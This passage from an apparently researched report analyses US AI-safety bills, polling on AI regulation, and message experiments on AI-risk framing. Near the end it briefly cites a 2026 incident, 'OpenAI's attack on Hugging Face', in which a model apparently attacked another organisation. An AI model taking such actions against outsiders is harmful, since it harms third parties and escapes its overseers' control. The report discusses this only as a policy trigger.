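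The sponsors had also reduced preemption. The bill would now override new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, rather than block state laws on model development. This won over some critics. Charlie Bullock, who had considered the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption clause, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", King reports. The Alliance for a Better Future, the group with a socially conservative policy council, called it "a serious step forward" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Despite its concern about Big Tech, the group was evidently open to a national standard for frontier models.

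This support did not lead to a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would try to force through a bill of their choosing after the election, and Hashim and Irwin named the FRONTIER Act as one possibility.

Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19, after Democrats won both chambers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it would set a federal floor and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Obernolte was no longer a sponsor, although Trahan said they were still talking. Trahan may have decided she no longer needed to offer preemption because a Democratic majority was coming. But the bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature,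 so losing its Republican co-lead hurt its chances.

### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

Two stronger proposals followed within weeks. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then released a draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

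| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE AI draft | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party support | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Democratic lead, no Republican co-lead | Two Democrats, one Republican | Democratic lead |
| Who checks the models or companies | Licensed organizations and auditors | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
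| Safety requirement | Companies write plans; outsiders judge whether the largest companies' practices are adequate | No binding federal safety standards | Government sets binding standards | Government must approve a model before release |
| Power to stop a model | In an emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Overrides some new ones | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three current bills. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Most of the bill's measures would not apply for 18 months, though, and AI could advance a great deal in that time.

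The strongest bill is therefore the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, which complicates the idea that advocates must ask for less to win Republicans. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy explains her support in terms that would also suit a transparency bill: clear rules, an outside check on companies' work, and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Advocates can apparently make the same appeals for a strong bill as for a weak one. Still, Maloy is one member of the House, and the narrower July bill attracted three Republicans.

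### Do narrow laws lead to stronger ones?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments have to act before they understand AI well, and that a disclosure law can produce the evidence for better rules later. It calls SB 53 a critical first step that inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, but says it should not be the last.

Events so far fit this account. Illinois added mandatory audits in 2026, and California set up its system for designating independent assessors the same year. Demand for regulation in California continued after SB 53 passed. On November 18, a report that Newsom had commissioned proposed giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January.

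It is harder to show that SB 53 caused the later proposals. The state's first annual summary of safety incidents is not due until January 2027, so the November report could not have relied on it. The AI incidents of 2026 also gave legislators an obvious reason to act, even if no state had passed a disclosure law. SB 53 may also miss some of the most useful evidence. Its drafters narrowed certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer might not have to report a near miss.

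New York's experience supports the opposing view, that weak disclosure laws satisfy the demand for action and become the most that can pass. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act when Newsom signed SB 53. The version it passed allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, ten times the limit in the final law, which closely resembles California's. SB 53 gave New York a working model, but it also gave opponents of the stronger version a milder text to point to.

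Federal legislation raises similar worries. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in 2026, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation. After passing any AI law, members of Congress could tell voters that they had dealt with the problem, and companies could ask for time to see whether it worked. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies warned that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

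Preemption makes the danger much greater, because it legally bars further rules that would otherwise face only political obstacles. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Great American AI Act would have placed a similar restriction on states. Its June draft would have barred California for three years from enforcing a cap on recursive self-improvement, because such a cap specifically regulates how companies develop models. A disclosure law without preemption leaves legislators free to try again, in Congress or in the states.

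## Commissioned polls and how lobbyists use them

Legislators who can't judge whether an AI audit would work still want to know what voters think of it, so interest groups pay for polls and take the results to lawmakers. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk, is unusually open about its reasons. Its September 2024 release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, describes a plan to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and "pressure lawmakers to take action". Opponents of regulation also commission polls, and the two sides often get opposite results on the same bill.

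### From the client to the Senate

The Institute for Family Studies was already criticizing the moratorium on state AI laws when it polled on it in June 2025. It worked with YouGov, which also polls for The Economist, so a senator's aide would probably recognize the name. The poll surveyed 763 people who had voted in 2024. Limiting the sample to voters made the results more relevant to politicians and let the institute compare Trump voters with Harris voters.

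*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a YouGov poll that asked whether people supported or opposed legislation that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The poll found that 55 percent opposed it, 18 percent supported it, and 27 percent were not sure. The question included no arguments, which makes it one of the fairer ones in this debate, but it didn't quite describe the bill. The article explains that the Senate version let states regulate AI if they gave up certain federal funds, including money for broadband.

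The institute opened its article with three highlights, each with a link for posting it online: the 3-to-1 margin, the bipartisan opposition and the agreement across age groups. The ratio is accurate but leaves out the quarter of voters who had no opinion. Further down, the article reports that Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points, though they were more often unsure than Harris voters. That margin was probably the most useful number for anyone lobbying a Republican senator.

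The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, evidently written by the committee's Democrats, quotes the article's warning about state laws against pornographic deepfakes but leaves out the poll.

Congressional leaders did receive a figure from another poll on the moratorium, but it was misleading. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported on a survey of 1,022 voters by the firm Echelon Insights. The survey found that 59 percent opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill, while 81 percent agreed with a statement that was much easier to support, which called AI exciting but risky and added that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

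The campaign preferred the larger number. By mid-June, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* cited a figure of more than four in five voters. After the Senate removed the moratorium, Common Sense Media and more than 100 other organizations wrote to the leaders of both chambers and listed "4 in 5 of Americans" as part of the public outcry against it. The letter did not mention that the direct question had produced 59 percent.

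Lawmakers also quote polls to one another. In November 2025, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui opposed a new attempt at preemption by citing a survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The survey came from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology. As the letter reports it, the finding does not distinguish between state and federal rules, so a senator who wanted to replace state laws with a strict federal one could have quoted it too.

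### Polls for one legislator

Members of Congress can easily dismiss national polls, so lobbyists try to show them what their own voters think. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, commissioned Public Policy Polling to survey the districts of Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte in May 2026, while the two were negotiating the Great American AI Act.

Tech Oversight Project timed the releases as part of its lobbying. On June 1, it published the results from Trahan's district in *Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Congresswoman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) and said it hoped she would "back away from negotiations". Three days later, as the draft bill came out, it added the results from Obernolte's district in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

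The full questionnaire is in Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026). The firm told Obernolte's voters by phone and text that his legislation would "weaken or water down" California laws that protect people from dangers including biological weapons and "massive loss to human life". It then asked whether Congress should weaken those laws or keep them. The question did not mention that the bill would also create federal rules for frontier models.

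Even with that wording, only 56 percent wanted to keep the laws, while 16 percent wanted to weaken them and 29 percent were not sure. Tech Oversight Project published the 56 percent without the other two figures. It also called the respondents "likely voters" and "constituents", but the pollster had surveyed likely primary voters, a smaller group that tends to be older and more partisan than the general electorate.

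The Institute for Family Studies has also tailored its polls to particular audiences. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* warns Republicans that they will lose votes in their own strongholds if AI development is unrestrained. *Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*, Toscano and Bailey's report on a Utah survey, tells state lawmakers that if they pass strict AI laws, they can "rest assured that Utahns are with them".

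### Margins of error

Breakdowns by party, state or age are less precise than the overall result because they depend on fewer people. For a random sample, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the share of people who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people in the sample. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 percent of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when *p* is one half. With 1,000 people it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. For a subgroup of 300, such as the Republicans in a national poll, it is 5.7 points.

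Weighting usually makes both margins wider. Some groups are less likely to answer polls, so pollsters give more weight to the members who do. If young men's share of the sample is half their share of the population, each of them counts twice. The result then depends more on a few individuals, much as if the pollster had interviewed fewer people.

Statisticians estimate a sample's effective size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose half of 1,000 people have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the effective sample is 1,000² ÷ 1,250, or 800. The margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 3.5. With the same mix of weights, a subgroup of 300 has an effective size of 240, and its margin rises from 5.7 points to 6.3.

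Few sponsors show whether they adjusted their margins of error for weighting. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives a margin of 5.2 points for 1,000 Californians, compared with 3.1 under the simple formula for a random sample. If weighting explains the whole difference, the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 355 people. The margins that Tech Oversight Project published, 3.3 points for 866 people and 3.9 for 637, match the simple formula, so they make no allowance for weighting. AIPI's larger margin may therefore reflect fuller reporting of uncertainty rather than a less precise poll.

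Opponents of the moratorium led by 37 points, so sampling error could not have reversed the result. Question wording can have a much larger effect than sampling error. Fox News (2026) notes alongside its own polls that wording and question order can influence results, and the margin of error does not account for these effects.

### Rival polls on preemption

Two weeks before the Institute for Family Studies ran its survey, the trade association TechNet paid Morning Consult to ask 2,065 registered voters about state AI laws. The *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) appeared to show that the public supported the industry's position. In November the institute asked about preemption again, this time as part of the annual defense bill, and published the result as *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*.

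| Sponsor and date | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Whether the budget bill should preempt state AI regulation for ten years | 59% opposed |
| TechNet, June 2025 | Whether people preferred "a single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| TechNet, the same question at the end of the survey | As above | 76% national, 24% states |
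| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Whether Congress should block states from regulating AI for ten years | 55% opposed, 18% in favor |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Whether Congress should block state regulation through a military spending bill | 57% opposed, 19% in favor |

These answers are compatible. A voter can want a single national policy and still object to stopping the states from regulating AI before one exists, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Common Sense Media found that 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option TechNet did not offer in its question.

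TechNet's poll also did not let respondents answer "don't know" to its main question. Most of the later questions offered that option, and between 14 and 23 percent of respondents chose it. If a similar share had been able to choose it on the main question, the 71 percent figure would probably have been lower.

Morning Consult put nine more items to the same people before asking the question again. Almost all presented national rules favorably, with references to beating China and helping startups, and only one included an argument for letting states lead. The preference for a national policy rose by just five points, so the original answer options helped TechNet more than the arguments did. Because everyone saw the same items, the survey also can't show which ones had an effect. A message test could show this by assigning different messages to people at random.

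In its summary, TechNet made stronger claims than respondents had agreed to. Respondents agreed that state and local authorities "may not have" the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities, but TechNet wrote that they "do not have" it. Respondents also agreed that 50 sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI, but TechNet wrote that such laws would "entrench big AI developers". Linda Moore, TechNet's president, cited the 76 percent of voters who supported a single national policy without mentioning that 71 percent had supported one before they saw the arguments. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found 75 percent support in November.

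One of TechNet's findings helps its opponents. Seventy percent of respondents agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", which sounds closer to support for a federal floor than for a moratorium.

### SB 1047 and the pollsters' defense

The polls on California's SB 1047 disagreed much more directly. In August 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Adam Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 46 percent of likely voters opposed the bill and 28 percent supported it. A month earlier, AIPI had found 20 percent opposed and 59 percent in favor.

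The difference comes largely from what each pollster told people about the bill. Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm Bold Decision, first mentioned estimates that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. He then said SB 1047 would create a new agency and expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars, and that such rules might drive companies away. He didn't mention safety tests or catastrophic harm, and he gave no arguments for the bill.

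AIPI presented both sides. It said the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. It then gave supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' complaints about fearmongering, red tape and harm to small developers. A critic could still object that the first sentence used the attractive phrase "safety tests".

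After such criticism, AIPI wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher skeptical of regulating AI. The new question mentioned audits, a state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It put the opponents' case first and included their argument that the bill would concentrate power by harming open-source AI. AIPI reported that 62 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. An earlier AIPI poll, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, had found 65 percent support for the bill as written.

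The pollsters' best defense is that the result barely changed when an opponent helped write the question, which suggests that the earlier poll's wording had not created the majority. They can also argue that few people know what is in a state AI bill, so a question without any description would measure guesses. Rosenblatt could make the same argument and say that he was testing how voters would react to the opponents' campaign. His number would then be a forecast of what one-sided advertising might achieve, but his memo presented it as what Californians thought.

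Offering only two answers can inflate support in a poll, even for a popular bill. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), conducted for Economic Security Project Action, gave respondents two choices on SB 1047, and 80 percent backed the bill while 20 percent would have rejected it. YouGov weighted the sample by US Census region, so it was probably national, and most respondents would have had no vote in California.

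### Support and salience

A legislator can ignore a large majority if those voters care more about something else. AIPI admitted in its 2024 release that AI was less salient than other issues. In its July survey on SB 1047, 59 percent supported the bill, but 47 percent said their representative's support for it would make no difference to their vote. Another 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for the representative, and 16 percent said less likely.

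Even those answers probably overstate how much the bill mattered. The respondents had just spent several minutes answering questions about AI, and they could tell a pollster that a vote on AI would be decisive without having to act on it. A better test is to ask people what the most important issue is before mentioning any particular subject. The Economist/YouGov (2026) lists that question second in its November survey, right after one about the direction of the country.

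The events of 2026 made AI a more prominent issue for voters, but not their top concern. In May, nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that regulating AI was urgent. Just before the midterms, respondents to an AP-NORC survey still ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). A separate poll in the same article found that 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their own community. Some of those people may have seen AI as part of the living-costs issue, since many blame data centers for their electricity bills.

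Support also tends to fall when a question mentions a drawback of regulation. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79 percent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them, but only 57 percent wanted more government oversight even if it slowed AI progress. The two questions differ in other ways, but opponents of a bill will talk about its drawbacks, so the lower figure is a better guide to how the bill would fare in a campaign.

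Strength of feeling can make up for some of this. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 36 percent of voters strongly opposed the moratorium and only 7 percent strongly favored it. A senator who voted for it could expect complaints from some of the strong opponents and very little thanks.

### Whether polls change votes

Little evidence suggests that a commissioned poll has decided whether an AI bill became law. In August 2024, The American Prospect reported that the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting a poll against SB 1047 just before the final floor votes. The chamber got the poll into Politico's California newsletter but did not at first publish the full results. The legislature passed the bill anyway. Newsom then vetoed it, although Californians in AIPI's July survey had favored signing it by 52 percent to 14 percent.

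Opponents of the 2025 moratorium didn't always use the favorable polls they had. At the event transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Senators Maria Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee cited no surveys, although Common Sense Media had published its poll three weeks earlier. They talked about the state laws that would disappear and the people those laws protected. Cantwell described constituents who had paid a fee to someone posing as the actor Kevin Costner.

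The effect of the district polls is harder to judge. Trahan and Obernolte published their draft despite them, but seven weeks later they reduced its preemption in the FRONTIER Act. The polls may have contributed to that change, but so may ARI's advertisements against Trahan and a late-May appeal to her from more than 40 organizations, led by Tech Oversight. A poll seems most likely to help a legislator who already wants to vote the way its sponsor favors and needs something to show a nervous colleague.

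## What message experiments found

Message tests go further than polls by comparing how people respond to different messages. Organizations that want more AI regulation have run several to find out which harm to talk about, and academics have run others. Most of these tests took place before the incidents of 2026.

### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct American comparison of frames. The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to interest the public in AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

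Everyone in the survey saw messages on all or most of the themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four messages picked at random. The person chose the most and the least compelling of the four as a reason to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is

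(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

With 15 questions of four messages each, a message came up about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all. A message chosen as "most" 700 times and "least" 1,050 times would score −0.1.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that campaigners can word that theme in several ways without lowering its score much.

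The scores only rank the messages against one another. Because every question produces one winner and one loser, some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 make people want to act. The existential messages scored lower than the others, but that doesn't show they had no effect. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and focus groups gave a reason to doubt the prediction about jobs. Participants cared deeply about losing work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a reason for political action.

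Each theme had three messages, so one weak message can pull down a theme's average. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", which pulled its average down.

The paper's results count more against messages about extinction than against messages about catastrophe, although its title suggests that talk of catastrophe fails in general. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This finding is useful to anyone lobbying Republicans, and it fits the short list of biological and nuclear threats that Ted Cruz used to describe his draft bill.

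### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, used a stronger design. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. In summaries of the March 2026 results, environmental harm scored 100 on the group's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14.

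Because the top harm scored 100, the index probably scores each harm relative to the most effective one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers everyone, so it does not show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

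The trial may also have been too small to detect modest differences in signing. The group's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included a plan for eight groups of readers. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people. If a quarter signed, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 6 percentage points. The proposal also listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting would not mobilize people outside it.

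Extinction did worst in both the British and American tests, but the theme that did best differed. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, so it is unknown whether jobs would still have come first with one included. Voters' hostility to data centers suggests that an environmental theme would do well in the United States too.

Anger was reportedly the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. The researchers randomly assigned what participants read, but not how angry they felt, so people already inclined to act may have been angrier.

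### Victims and audiences

Stories about children may do well partly because they feature a particular child. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one story about harm from AI and reported their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics. Readers found the victim stories more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this vividness accounted for the difference.

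An advocate who fears extinction has no victim to describe, unlike Megan Garcia, although a story about a researcher resigning at least centers on a person. The experiment measured readers' concern but not whether they would act on it.

Seismic has also tried to find out whom to address. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and named five groups that it considered closest to taking action. As Trippenbach and colleagues explain, respondents placed themselves between opposed statements on 15 questions. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together, sorted people into 20 groups, and selected five that combined worry about AI with a habit of civic action. The paper recommends starting with two of them:

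- **Tech-Positive Urbanites** use AI heavily, often have mid-level office jobs and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost all of their work.
- **World Guardians** vote, sign petitions and follow the news. They worry about society more than about their own jobs, and 60 percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

This survey shows who says they would act, but because it was not an experiment, it doesn't show which message would persuade them. Respondents were split into twenty groups across five countries, so the average group has only about 100 Americans. The World Guardians may be easy to recruit, but they lean socially progressive, and a Republican senator could reasonably assume that most of them would never vote for him.

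### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the "distraction hypothesis". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three preregistered tests of it, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. Participants in the February and June experiments were American, and half of those in the May experiment were British.

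Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. They then asked participants what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

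The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing. A star marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Belief | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
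| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance.

Only one result in the table suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In the other rows, the extinction headlines left concern about present harms unchanged or slightly raised it. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones throughout.

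This is good evidence that a campaign can warn the public about extinction without making people care less about deepfakes. It is much weaker evidence about Congress. A participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a committee that spends a morning on one has to put off the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. In the House, at least, talk of extinction did not prevent a floor vote on children's online safety in 2026.

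### Conservatives and liberals

Few tests were designed to compare messages by party. The most recent is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports on focus groups from July and August. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

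Both sides supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included Energy Department tests, incident reports, a kill switch and stronger export controls on chips. This supports giving each audience its own reason for the same bill, and suggests that a campaign may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction first.

Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they were warier of regulation as an idea than of any particular measure. An advocate could describe a specific measure, such as an audit, without using the word "regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, but most of them favored a binding international agreement, a position closer to Bernie Sanders's than to Steve Bannon's. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce its rules competently.

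A focus group is weak evidence for these findings, because participants hear one another and are too few to represent the country. The report doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants. It also says the opposing script was full of weak arguments, such as miraculous claims about health and food production. An industry lobbyist would probably have talked about jobs lost to China.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic research firm Blue Rose Research, pools survey experiments on more than 1,000 short political videos. The firm estimated how much each video increased support for Democrats, and found that populist videos about AI increased it more than videos on other topics. The example in the report predicts mass unemployment and promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, at the expense of "corporations and billionaires". It ends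 by telling viewers that the other side works for "the bots".

The message works by moving people toward one party, which is a success for a Democratic candidate but closer to a warning for a campaign that needs Republican senators. The remedies in the example are also unrelated to making models safer.

### Experiments on legislators

In late 2021 two researchers tried different messages on the people who write the laws. As Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, recount, they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. Each office got one of six messages at random, or about 1,200 offices per message. The emails varied in two ways:

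- **Content.** Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank.
- **Frame.** Some were about economic and technological competition, others about ethics and social effects.

The researchers counted clicks on the links and looked at who registered for or attended a webinar. According to their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information raised it by 28 percent, compared with the plain description. Stories and expert information did about equally well, as did the two frames, and the researchers found no difference by party.

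Those percentages are relative. If 5 offices in 100 had clicked on the plain email, a 34 percent increase would mean that between 6 and 7 did. Staff may also have done much of the clicking, and opening a fact sheet doesn't commit anyone to a bill. The experiment does show that stories can get a legislator's attention. But none of the emails was about extinction or catastrophe, so it doesn't show that stories about those risks would, which is a bigger limitation for AI safety campaigns.

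The finding of no party difference may also be out of date. *How new issues become polarized* finds that state AI policy had room for bipartisanship between 2017 and 2022, partly because neither party owned the issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. That room shrank as lobbying became more coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. An email about AI ethics that seemed harmless to a Republican office in 2021 might seem partisan now.

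An experiment outside AI came closer to measuring votes. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) used support for pending proposals as its outcome. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly selected four for each member, so he could compare how briefed and unbriefed legislators treated the same bill. The center presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers responding to expertise.

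An AI safety group could copy this design by deliberately leaving some offices unbriefed. Campaigners would find this hard to accept during a campaign, but the group would learn whether its briefings changed positions. ControlAI's record of signers cannot show this because it has no comparison group.

### From a protest to a committee vote

The studies measured different outcomes, and a message can do well on one without affecting the next.

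| Outcome | Who measured it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Belief or concern | Hoes and Gilardi; *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | Whether the person wants a law |
| Support for particular policies | Engagious | Whether it survives a good opposing argument |
| Willingness to act | Trippenbach and colleagues; Social Change Lab | Whether the person would follow through |
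| A signature on a petition | Social Change Lab | Whether any legislator would care |
| Support for a party | Blue Rose Research | Whether it costs votes in the other party |
| A click or webinar registration | Schiff and Schiff | Whether the legislator would back a bill |
| Support for a real bill | Zelizer | Whether AI bills work the same way |

A protest needs a small number of very committed people. A message that moves 1 percent of a city of a million and irritates everyone else could put 10,000 people on the street, which would be a very large turnout for AI safety. On the 22-member committee that approved Josh Hawley's chatbot bill, 1 percent is less than one member. A committee vote takes a majority, and the last members to join are usually the least enthusiastic.

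Warnings about extinction may still help recruit activists. Message tests report averages, and the theme with the worst average could produce the most dedicated supporters. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people already in the AI safety movement, though they consider those people unusual.

Legislators also hear messages under different conditions from survey respondents, who read a sentence or a few headlines. Members of Parliament who met ControlAI could ask questions and look through a list of Nobel laureates. The extinction argument depends on credibility and explanation, so cutting it to one line probably weakens it more than it would a story about a child. This may be why the argument came last with the British public, although one in three of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed had signed its statement by May 2025.

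Once persuaded, a legislator still has to choose a bill, listen to the companies that oppose it and consider who will be angry. Anger at an industry may bring out a crowd, but it doesn't help an undecided committee member choose between an audit and a ban, and the crowd may not be people the member listens to. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research center, finds that state legislators' agendas follow politically engaged partisans in their states especially closely. To influence a Republican, a campaign would want to know what moves active Republicans in that state, which a national average can hide.

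### Before and after an incident

The two rounds of focus groups provide the best evidence that a real incident changes how people respond. In July, Engagious used a script to argue that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, the details of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had come out, and the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what the model had done. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

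The firm also made other changes between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, and it admitted in the script that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes might have helped, and a proper test would have given the old and new scripts to similar people at the same time. Still, the result gives advocates reason to be wary of relying on the authority of AI executives when they speak to conservatives.

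It also fits the theory in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which attributes the weakness of extinction messages partly to the lack of any precedent. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, showed an equally terrible event but did affect public opinion. In the paper's account, this was because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. By that reasoning, AI incidents should make warnings about loss of control more persuasive than they were in October 2025. They would help warnings about extinction less, because nobody died in the Hugging Face attack and people would still avoid thinking about their own deaths.

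Legislators made the same connection. On September 3, the sponsors of three state frontier AI safety laws called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

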